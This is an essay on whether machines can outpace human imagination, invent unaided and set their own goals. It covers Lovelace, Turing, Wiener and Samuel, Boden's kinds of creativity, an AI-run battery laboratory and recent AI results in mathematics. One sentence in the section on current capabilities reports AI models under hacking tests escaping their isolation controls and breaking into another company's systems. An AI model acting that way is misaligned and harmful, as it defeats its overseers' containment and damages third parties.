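# Whether machines could outpace human imagination, innovate on their own and set their own goals

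## The questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, planning experiments and writing. People have long worried that such machines will come up with things nobody could have thought of, invent without anyone's help, and pursue aims of their own. The opposite view goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing.

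At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is an agent, not just another tool, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He compared it to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and can also invent new kinds of knives. He imagined AI creating financial devices so complicated that people would understand them no better than a horse understands the coins it sees change hands. He also compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost his country to them, in a story Harari calls part myth.

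The worry does not depend on machines being conscious. In *No ghost in the machine*, a letter to the Arizona Daily Star, Robert Gavlak points out that deterministic processes can have unpredictable outcomes, and that a program that rewrites its own code might grow far past its initial limits without being aware of it. He rejects the reassurance that computers cannot have motives because they are deterministic. In *AI: Humanity's greatest opportunity or its most dangerous gamble?*, a newspaper column, Majid Rafizadeh imagines a system that keeps building a better version of itself, and asks whether people could still determine what it would do once it was more capable than they are. He calls the extreme scenarios speculative.

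Many people who share the unease use the technology anyway. A team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults online in July 2026 and weighted the sample to match the population. According to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 72% had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Half said they were worried about AI, and daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else.

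### Three claims

The worry contains three claims that people usually make in one breath:

- Machines produce things that people could not have imagined.
- Machines invent without people.
- Machines set goals that people did not specify.

Harari's example of finance that humans can't understand illustrates the claim about imagination, his knife that invents knives illustrates the claim about invention, and his mercenaries illustrate the claim about goals. Each claim can be true even if the other two are false.

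Suppose some mathematicians choose a problem, run a program on it, redirect the program every hour, and get a proof that depends on an idea no human would have had. The proof goes beyond human imagination, but the program did not work alone, and its only goal was the one the mathematicians gave it.

Suppose instead that an automated laboratory runs for six months without human help and produces a slightly stronger glue. Any competent chemist could still have thought of the recipe, and the owners had set the goal of making glue.

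A machine could have a goal that no one specified and still not innovate or outpace human imagination. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If a cleaning robot somehow came to pursue that goal without anyone specifying it, the robot would have invented nothing, and its only output would be a number.

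So a startling result alone is not evidence that a machine worked independently or had its own aims. Ross King's survey of machines that do research, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), similarly separates how much a system does unaided from how good its work is. King notes that a closely bounded system may make an important discovery, while a fully independent one may produce work that is trivial or wrong.

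### Four levels of choice

A machine that is "deciding for itself" may be making any of four levels of choice: the means to a goal, the intermediate goals along the way, the problem to work on, or the ultimate goal that the work serves. The example of people telling a system to find a better battery material can illustrate all four levels.

Something close to this has happened. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in Berkeley, California, that mix and heat powders inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box. The team wanted solid compounds that lithium ions move through easily, since these could replace the liquid in today's batteries. People set the aim, high conductivity in a chloride with a crystal structure called spinel, and designed the first 77 samples. GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, then read the results and proposed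 what to make next. Over 53 days the laboratory made 352 samples, 263 of which the model had proposed. People still did some of the handling, such as sealing samples for X-ray measurement.

The model routinely chose the means: which metals to combine, in what proportions, and sometimes at what temperature. An early compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre. The model attributed this to an incomplete reaction and raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. A closely related compound then reached 0.144, about three times as much. Few samples passed the team's combined test of conductivity and purity, but the number rose from one of the model's first 75 to four of its last 75.

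The model also set intermediate goals. One compound containing iron and indium conducted better than the plain iron version, and the model tried to find out why. The cause could have been gaps among the lithium atoms that helped the ions move, or a second compound in the powder. The model designed a sample that left out the indium but kept the gaps, and the conductivity rose again, to nearly four times that of the plain iron compound. The team had told the model to look for anomalies and explain them, but the model came up with this question and the experiment to address it. The same idea, applied to manganese, led to a compound much like one that chemists had already reported. The model therefore did much of the inventing here, but the result was well within human imagination.

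The laboratory never chose its problem, and in one case this limited what it studied. A promising mixture of manganese, iron, yttrium and indium kept turning out impure, with 15 to 30% of its weight in a material without the spinel structure. The model wrote in its reasoning that this impurity might be partly responsible for the good conductivity. A chemist who was free to choose might have dropped spinels and studied the impurity. But the instructions gave priority to spinels, so the model ran several more experiments to try to remove the impurity, without success. A system that could choose its problem might even switch from batteries to water filters because it judged that filters would do more good.

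Even that system would be serving a goal that someone had given it, which is to do good with new materials. A machine that set its own ultimate goal would decide whether research should serve human needs, understanding for its own sake, or some purpose no researcher has ever considered.

King grades scientific autonomy on a scale from 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to 5. At level 3, a system picks and runs experiments to answer a question that people have set. The Berkeley laboratory is roughly at this level. At level 4, the system frames subsidiary questions within a broad field chosen by people, and at level 5 it identifies the important problems itself. The scale has no level for a machine that decides whether to do science at all. In August 2026, King judged that existing systems usually work in fields chosen by people and rarely decide for themselves which problems are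 important.

### How a goal gets into a machine

Specification means whatever people tell a machine to achieve. The four main ways to tell it are instructions, programs, rewards and training data, and current systems usually combine several.

The oldest method is to write rules. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team built in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. Its makers wrote down what expert chemists knew and added a procedure for searching through candidate structures. A programmer can point to the goal of such a program in its code.

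A reward function is a rule that scores a machine's behaviour, and reinforcement learning is training that changes the machine to raise that score. If r(s, a) is the score for taking action a in situation s, training searches for the way of acting with the highest expected total of r over time. For a chess program, the rule might be one point for a win and nothing otherwise. For the battery search, it might be the measured conductivity of any sample that is at least 80% spinel, and zero for the rest. The rule doesn't specify how to earn the points. The machine tries different actions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

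Language models, the programs behind chatbots, get their aims less directly. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, set out the procedure. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

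The model is first trained on an enormous body of human writing, including most of the web, until it gives real text a high probability. This stage scores only prediction and sets no goal for the model to pursue in the world. However, the writing is full of people stating and pursuing goals, and the model learns to continue writing of that kind. A shorter round of reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well, based on people's ratings or checks on qualities such as correctness.

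The prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the finished model, comes last. A new prompt, such as "translate this letter" or "find a better battery material", can redirect the same model within seconds. Fei and colleagues ran GPT-5 under different prompts in the same laboratory. When prompted to explain anomalies, the model mostly kept to the same elements and varied their proportions or the temperature. It more often brought in new elements when prompted for general patterns.

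An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act as well as answer. As Franceschelli and Musolesi describe it, on each pass the surrounding program gives the model the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, perhaps to search a database or run a piece of code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's next input and repeats the process until the model writes a final answer with no command. Franceschelli and Musolesi use "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process, and call a system a workflow when developers have set the steps beforehand. By that stricter definition, the battery system was closer to a workflow, because its builders had fixed the order of the steps and left the model to decide what to test.

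### Goals and autonomy

An ultimate goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Much of the literature, Bostrom included, calls it the "final goal".

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Purer samples were an instrumental goal in the battery search. If purity had turned out not to matter, there would have been no reason to keep seeking it. Bostrom writes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more, but has a reason to protect its ultimate goals.

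In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "autonomy". Engineers use the word for operational autonomy, which means acting without human guidance towards a goal that is already fixed. A self-driving car, for example, decides when to brake or change lanes, but someone else gave it the goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. They could have programmed it with a different goal, such as knocking over stop signs.

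Full autonomy, which is what philosophers usually mean by "autonomy", is choosing one's own ultimate goal. Totschnig takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who spoke of giving oneself the law, which is also roughly what the word's Greek roots mean. A person who resolves to devote her life to knowledge or justice is autonomous in this sense.

Of the four levels, operational autonomy can cover the means, the intermediate goals and even the problem, as long as the ultimate goal stays as people set it. Only full autonomy includes the ultimate goal. Authors switch between the two meanings without noticing. Totschnig cites a 2004 model by Witkowski and Stathis, who require an autonomous machine to set its own agenda of goals but give it a fixed order of preferences that determines which goals it will pick, so it chooses only instrumental goals.

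### What AI can do in December 2026

Language models now pass university exams and write and repair software. As agents, they carry out long stretches of research, in which they read the literature, propose hypotheses, analyse data and send instructions to laboratory robots. The program AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. GPT-5.2, a later model than the one in the Berkeley laboratory, derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in expressions it had simplified itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that another version of the model reached the same formula and wrote a formal proof of it. In July 2026, Rafizadeh recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking skills had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. King concluded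 in August that, across science as a whole, no system yet matched the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. People still supplied most of the objectives, the instruments and the list of permitted actions.

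## Whether a machine can produce something that was not put into it

Lovelace made her remark in the long notes she added to her English translation of a French paper, published in 1843. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, had based the paper on Babbage's 1840 lectures in Turin about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Babbage never finished. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. The engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth.

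Lovelace accepted that the engine might produce results people didn't already know, though she denied that it would originate them. It could work through a formula that nobody had worked through, so long as somebody knew the steps. One use she had in mind was the theory of the Moon's motion, where published calculations of nearly 300 coefficients agreed exactly on only about a third. People could also make up arbitrary laws for a series of numbers and use the engine to deduce results they would not otherwise have thought of, but she expected little practical use from that.

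Her remark is usually taken as an argument about machines in general:

1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. Whatever follows from an order originates with the people who gave it, and not with the machine.
3. Therefore machines originate nothing.

The first premise claims more than Lovelace did. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing pointed out that her sentence does not contain the word "only". He also thought she was judging from the limited evidence she had. Any digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other, so if some later computer could originate things, an Analytical Engine with enough of both could have done so too.

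### Surprise

Turing answered the objection in two ways. First, he said that machines often surprised him. He would calculate in a hurry, assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and be astonished by the result. He expected critics to say that the surprise was his own creative act and no credit to the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a machine, a person or a book.

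He blamed the opposite view on the assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to. If the assumption were true, there would be no point in working out consequences. It is false, because someone can know all the rules of chess and still fail to see that a move will lose the game.

In a BBC broadcast the following year, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, quotes the broadcast and objects that surprise is neither sufficient nor necessary for originating something. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone,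 because everyone expected it of her.

Delacroix also distinguishes trivial surprises, which come from people's limited memory and ability to calculate, from those that make people rethink what they thought they understood. Turing's voltages are among the trivial ones. A harder case is "move 37", which AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in 2016. No expert had foreseen its value, and it made experts question strategic assumptions that nearly all of them shared. Delacroix still denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The program found one legal move in a space of around 10^170 possibilities, and the experts' interpretation turned that move into a new view of the game. In her account, to originate something, one must be able to question the norms one starts from and try to make the departure intelligible to other people who share them.

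The examples of the rainbow and the theorem refute Turing's first reply, because surprise depends on the onlooker. Delacroix's own account of originality is less convincing. She writes that an output must have some future before anyone can be said to have originated something, and AlphaGo's move 37 had one. She also writes that originality lies in the effort and does not depend on success. AlphaGo fails by that standard, since it was only trying to win. But a human master who found the same move while only trying to win would fail too, and few Go players would deny that the idea was the master's own. Delacroix could answer that the master would at least understand which assumptions the move overturned.

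### A program that beat its author

Turing's second reply, which does not depend on anyone being surprised, is about machines that learn. He proposed writing a simple program for a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of writing a program for an adult mind. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing thought it would then be strange to insist that the machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

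He asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules for learning stay the same, and that learning changes only more limited rules, which hold for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because laws change under it while the procedure for making them remains.

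Turing had taught his own experimental machine only a few things, by methods that he called too unorthodox to count as a real success. A much better example came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program for playing checkers (draughts) was, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the earliest success stories in AI. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explains how such programs worked. The machine gives a score to each position it could move to, and picks the move with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum:

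V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the board, such as a lead in pieces or the freedom to move them, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. If the weights never change, a human opponent soon finds the machine's play rigid. A learning machine stops from time to time, analyzes its past games, and works out which weights best fit the ones it won. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may no longer work. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machine was markedly better than the man who had programmed it.

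A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the programmer contributes. Suppose there are two features, the lead in pieces (P) and the lead in available moves (M), and that the programmer guesses a weight of 1 for pieces and 0.1 for moves. The machine can capture a piece, which leaves it one piece ahead but four moves behind, or make a quiet move, which leaves the pieces level and puts it three moves ahead. It scores the two options like this:

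- Capture: (1 × 1) + (0.1 × −4) = 0.6
- Quiet move: (1 × 0) + (0.1 × 3) = 0.3

So it captures, and it goes on to lose the game. The programmer has also supplied a rule for learning:

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (z − V) × f

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and V is the score the machine gave to the position it chose. V was 0.6 and z was −1, so z − V is −1.6. The weight on pieces falls by 0.08 to 0.92. The weight on moves rises by 0.32 to 0.42, because both the error and the feature were negative. In the same position, the capture would now score −0.76 and the quiet move 1.26, so the machine would make the quiet move. One defeat is poor evidence about checkers, and a serious program would learn from many games.

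The programmer put in the rules of checkers, the two features, the first guesses at the weights, the learning rule and the values of z. Nobody put in the figure 0.42 or the assessment that freedom to move is worth more than a piece in this position. Both came from a game in which the opponent made half the moves.

A defender of Lovelace can say that the new weights were implicit all along, since the starting weights, the rule and the game determine them. That's correct, but every theorem in geometry is implicit in the axioms in the same sense, and it would be odd to say that whoever wrote down the axioms had proved all the theorems. So the first premise is true, apart from breakdowns, if it means that a machine never departs from its program. If it means that a machine never comes up with anything people didn't already know how to do, the checkers program refutes it. Its author could not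 have ordered the play that beat him, because he did not know how to play that well.

The program could change how much each feature counted, but its list of features was fixed, so it could not discover that some other aspect of the board mattered. Wiener also noticed that the checkers machines were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. They mostly used the same strategy throughout the game, although a nearly empty board calls for manoeuvring into position more than for direct attack. He thought a separate search for a late-game strategy would fix this, but somebody would have to build that search into the program.

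### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in animals and machines. He described the checkers machines in a December 1959 lecture, which the journal *Science* published in May 1960. He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought the belief was wrong, and also dangerous because it led people to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

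Wiener held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Checkers-playing machines showed originality in their tactics, which their opponents often could not foresee, and even in how they weighted their strategy. He ranked machines by what they could revise. The lowest type follows a fixed policy, and the second type, which engineers were just beginning to build, improves its policy by learning. He saw no definite limit to how many further levels machines might reach, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. As machines advanced, their designers would lose any effective understanding of how they reached their conclusions. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but feared they would do so too slowly to prevent harm.

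Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell. Learning machines might one day control the weapons in a nuclear war, and they would have to train on war games because nobody would survive enough real nuclear wars to train them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave can't be completely both, and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves had ended up directing their Roman masters.

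Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a condensed passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing "which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He adds that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

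Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, denied what Wiener took it to prove. Wiener has the better case on ideas, because the program came to play better checkers than Samuel had put into it. On intentions, the two men disagree less than they seem to. What Samuel calls subsidiary intentions are instrumental goals, and he allows that a machine can derive them. If the checkers program comes to seek freedom of movement, it does so because free movement goes with winning. Nearly all the disasters Wiener describes start from a purpose that people supplied, such as making bottles or scoring points. He urged people to be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really wanted, which assumes that people put it there. Only his comparison with slaves suggests a machine with purposes of its own, and he does not explain how a machine would acquire them.

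Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and his position had not softened nearly two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described as level-headed a paper that Wiener wrote in 1952, when Wiener still thought computers would always be severely limited. Samuel wrote that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", that events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified, and that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings.

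By then Samuel no longer believed that machines would remain limited, and he expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them. But in one draft he singled out Wiener's 1952 statement that the danger from machines lay in the human stupidity and shortcomings they embody, not in any independent will. Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, even though computers had become far more complex since then.

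### The Lovelace test

Other defenders of the objection have proposed a stricter standard for originality. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complain that Turing's own test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewards programmers for tricking the judges. They would instead ask whether the machine's designer can explain what it did. Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, gives the conditions. A machine A, designed by a person H, passes the Lovelace test if and only if:

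1. A produces an output o.
2. The output is not a fluke of the hardware, and comes from processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

Bringsjord would provisionally call a story-writing system creative if it produced a superb story that its programmer could not explain. The programmer can take as long as he likes, within reason, to look for an explanation.

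The Lovelace test rightly rules out programs that are merely unpredictable. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn from its answers how to predict the next one. The program fails the test because Turing, who wrote it, could explain every answer. Marks (2022), in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, defends the objection in a similar way. He accepts that programs often produce results nobody expected, and asks whether the programmer can explain them afterwards.

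Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could pass Bringsjord's test. The critics argue that anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time, and could work out which data led to it if the machine learns. Whether they are right depends on what counts as an explanation, a question Bringsjord himself raises. Samuel could explain his program's weights by pointing to the learning rule and the record of games. Similarly, the engineers behind a large language model can say that training made a certain sentence probable. If such a general explanation is enough, every machine fails, but if the explanation has to trace the sentence through billions of learned numbers, today's models pass easily, even when the sentence is dull.

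The test also makes originality depend on what people happen to know. Suppose no one can explain today how a machine found a proof, but a researcher explains it next year. The proof would then stop being original, although the way the machine found it had not changed. Nobody applies this test to people. A complete explanation of how Beethoven's brain produced the late quartets would not show that someone else had originated them.

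Riedl's replacement test does not require the machine's output to be unexplainable. A judge asks for a particular kind of work and sets conditions, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds one condition at a time until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds across many judges. According to Riedl, no story generator could pass in 2014, but language models now write such stories on request. However, a machine that passes has only done what someone ordered it to do, and Lovelace never doubted that machines could do that.

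### Orders, genes and upbringing

The second premise, that whatever follows from an order originates with the person who gave it, is hard to reconcile with ordinary commissions. Pope Julius II ordered the paintings on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, but Michelangelo originated them. One reply is that the pope did not make Michelangelo, whereas a programmer supplies a machine's entire method of working. This reply relies on a different premise, that someone can originate work only if they chose the make-up from which it results. By that standard, Michelangelo did not originate the paintings either, because he did not choose his genes, his parents or the city in which he learned to paint. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

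A critic can accept this and conclude that people don't originate anything either, but then the objection no longer separates people from machines. Samuel appealed to the human will instead. Bringsjord similarly lists free will and creativity among the properties that distinguish persons, and finds it hard to see how the usual designs for artificial agents could have either. This position needs an argument that the will is more than a brain at work. Samuel gives none in the passage and treats the alternative as absurd. Turing, who did not find it absurd, compared the mind to an onion, from which one strips off each function that has a mechanical explanation, and wondered whether anything would be left at the centre.

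Delacroix defends Lovelace on the ground that people can question the norms that formed them. This defence doesn't require a will that stands outside nature. She accepts that history and circumstance shape people's beliefs and desires, and that nobody creates from nothing.

That does point to a difference between an upbringing and a program. Evolution had no purpose for anyone. Parents often have one for their child, but they can't make the child adopt it, and a daughter from a family of lawyers may decide to be a potter. Samuel's program could not reject its purpose. In the worked example, the programmer fixed that purpose by setting z to 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If he had swapped the two values, the same lost game would have raised the weight on pieces to 1.02 and cut the weight on moves to 0.02, and the machine would have kept making the capture. Over many games it would have learned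 to lose just as readily, by the same method. It could not have learned from checkers which result to aim for, because it judged every change of weights by z.

Lovelace's objection, then, survives only as a claim about where the goal comes from. The machine learned from experience that freedom to move can be worth more than a piece, but a person gave it the goal of winning. Likewise, in the Berkeley battery laboratory, the language model proposed experiments, but people had decided what counted as success. Even the learning machine that Turing imagined would search for behaviour that satisfied its teacher "or some other criterion", and he did not say who or what would supply that criterion.

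## Kinds of novelty, and which of them machines have shown

Samuel's checkers program could outplay its author even if none of its moves would have surprised a champion. The philosopher Margaret Boden has terms for this difference. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she says a creative idea or object must be new, surprising and valuable, and she gives "new" two meanings. A P-creative (psychological) idea is new to whoever comes up with it. An H-creative (historical) idea is one that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve without ever having read *Macbeth*. Shakespeare thought of it first, but the girl has still shown real imagination.

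P-creativity is hard to establish for a language model, because any idea already in print may have been in its training data, which include most of the web. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) notes in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that a painting can look highly creative until we learn that the painter had hundreds of similar works to draw on. A model can't have copied an idea whole if the idea is new to history, so H-creativity in language models is rarer but easier to confirm, provided that someone searches the literature thoroughly.

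### Boden's three kinds

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Shakespeare did with sleep and knitting. Boden's machine example is JAPE, a 1990s program that makes punning riddles from a network of over 30,000 linked items, such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for a machine. Any computer can pair ideas, but choosing the worthwhile pairs takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, which programs then lacked. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from text.

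Exploratory creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a theory in chemistry. Someone exploring the space finds things its rules already allowed. Boden writes that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time doing this. Her machine examples include BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, which looked for mathematical relationships in old experimental data and rediscovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. Critics objected that BACON's makers had given it the question, and that the original scientists' greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics describes such things at all.

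Transformational creativity changes a conceptual space by altering or dropping one of its defining dimensions. As long as chemists assumed organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not conceive of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that it was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

Boden's machine example comes from a team at the University of Sussex, who used a program to make random changes to real electronic circuits and keep the best ones. They wanted an oscillator but got a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Nothing in the program specified that radio waves were relevant. The result depended on accidents, including a soldering iron left plugged in. Boden concludes that machines can sometimes transform a space, but doubts that anyone could reliably get them to do so on purpose.

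She also admits that the border between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any change to a rule, however small, makes something possible that wasn't before. She counts tweaks as exploration and leaves it to judgement whether a change is fundamental.

### The case that language models don't transform

Franceschelli and Musolesi use Boden's scheme to argue that AI agents built on language models combine and explore, but do not transform. They first distinguish two ways of judging creativity. The functionalist way is to judge only the product, by whether it is new, surprising and valuable. By this standard nature is creative, since shells and landscapes can be all three. The ontological way is to judge the process and whoever carries it out as well. It requires an interest in the task for its own sake, learning that builds on experience, and intention.

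In their view, agents have functionalist creativity, though not its highest form, and lack most of what ontological creativity requires. An agent can generate an answer, evaluate it and try again, much as people do in creative work. But its underlying model usually stays the same after each job, and it has no interest of its own in the work. These gaps are serious when deciding whether a machine deserves credit, but they matter less when assessing the danger of its inventions, because a financial instrument that nobody understands can ruin a bank whatever its inventor's motives. This section therefore looks first at what machines produce.

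For products, the argument has three steps:

1. A language model is a model of human text, so what it samples comes from within human thought.
2. Transformation requires a dimension that is absent from the examples.
3. So agents built on language models stop short of transformation.

On this view, letting an agent write its own tools doesn't help, because the same model writes them. Franceschelli and Musolesi classify GPT-5.2's physics formula as an extension of a pattern.

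The second step relies on Ord's idea of hyperpolation. Suppose we know the value of something at a set of points x₁, …, x_k and want to estimate it at a new point x. We look for weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_k x_k

If the weights can all be between 0 and 1, x lies among the known points, and the estimate is an interpolation. If some weight has to be negative or above 1, x lies beyond the known points but still on the line or plane that contains them, and the estimate is an extrapolation. If no weights work, x lies off that line or plane, and the estimate is a hyperpolation. With data at (0, 0) and (2, 0), an estimate at (1, 0) is an interpolation, one at (3, 0) is an extrapolation, and one at (1, 1) is a hyperpolation.

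It may seem that nobody could say anything useful about (1, 1). Ord's answer is a curve that scientists have measured along a single straight line:

f(x) = cos √(x² + 400)

If the arbitrary-looking 400 is really y², with y equal to −20 all along the line, the formula becomes cos √(x² + y²), which describes circular ripples spreading from a centre. The scientists had measured a slice through these ripples. The formula for the full pattern is simpler than the one for the slice, which is a reason to believe it, and it predicts heights all over the surface. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect this with abduction, inventing a new law to explain the evidence, which they think current models can't do.

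The first step is weaker than it looks, because a language model assigns some probability to every text, including a paper setting out a theory that nobody has thought of. (Some sampling methods do exclude the least likely tokens.) "Within human thought" can therefore only mean that the model is unlikely to produce such a paper, not that it can't.

The geometric definitions are also hard to apply. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data have many dimensions, a new example almost never falls among the old ones unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So strict interpolation hardly ever happens. Whether something is hyperpolation also depends on what counts as the data. Ord describes programs that turn a photograph into a short film. The photograph has no time dimension, so each film is a hyperpolation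 from it. But the programs have trained on many films, and Ord presumes that they learn the skill mostly by interpolating and extrapolating among those. Human writing likewise contains many accounts of people dropping an assumption that everyone shared, including Kekulé's, and a model might learn from these how to do the same.

That is only a possibility. In 2024 Ord found it suggestive that models of this kind had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. They have now produced hundreds, so we can look at what was new in them.

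### Moves, programs and experiments

In March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. The part of it that imitated human players put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000, but its search selected it anyway. The move was legal, so it was exploration within the rules of Go, but it also unsettled assumptions that experts shared and so helped to transform the human style of play. In 2017 DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, trained a new version from the rules alone, without human games, and it beat the 2016 program by 100 games to none. Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument does not cover these programs because neither was a language model. Still, AlphaGo did not stay close to the human examples it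 started from.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of its results is a new way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, as Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The method was new to history, but this was exploration because the method is a list of sums and products like Strassen's, with one fewer multiplication.

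Physicists have had similar help with the design of experiments. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, describes how Mario Krenn's team got stuck on a quantum experiment. Krenn left a program searching through possible set-ups overnight and came back to a counterintuitive one that worked. According to Leong, newer systems arrange lasers, lenses, mirrors and detectors into designs that are more precise than human ones. Nobody had imagined these arrangements, as the headline says, but people had invented every component, and nothing in the account suggests that the physics changed. The programs combined familiar parts, and they got further than people because they could search a vast number of arrangements without relying on intuition.

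### The quasi-Riemann proof

On October 6, 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups that each deal with one problem. The most celebrated concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers s, and the places where it equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) sets out this statement, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Previously, people could only rule out zeros in a region that got thinner as the imaginary part of s grew, as the mathematician Alex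 Kontorovich explains in a comment that thezvi quotes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Kontorovich said a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the proof.

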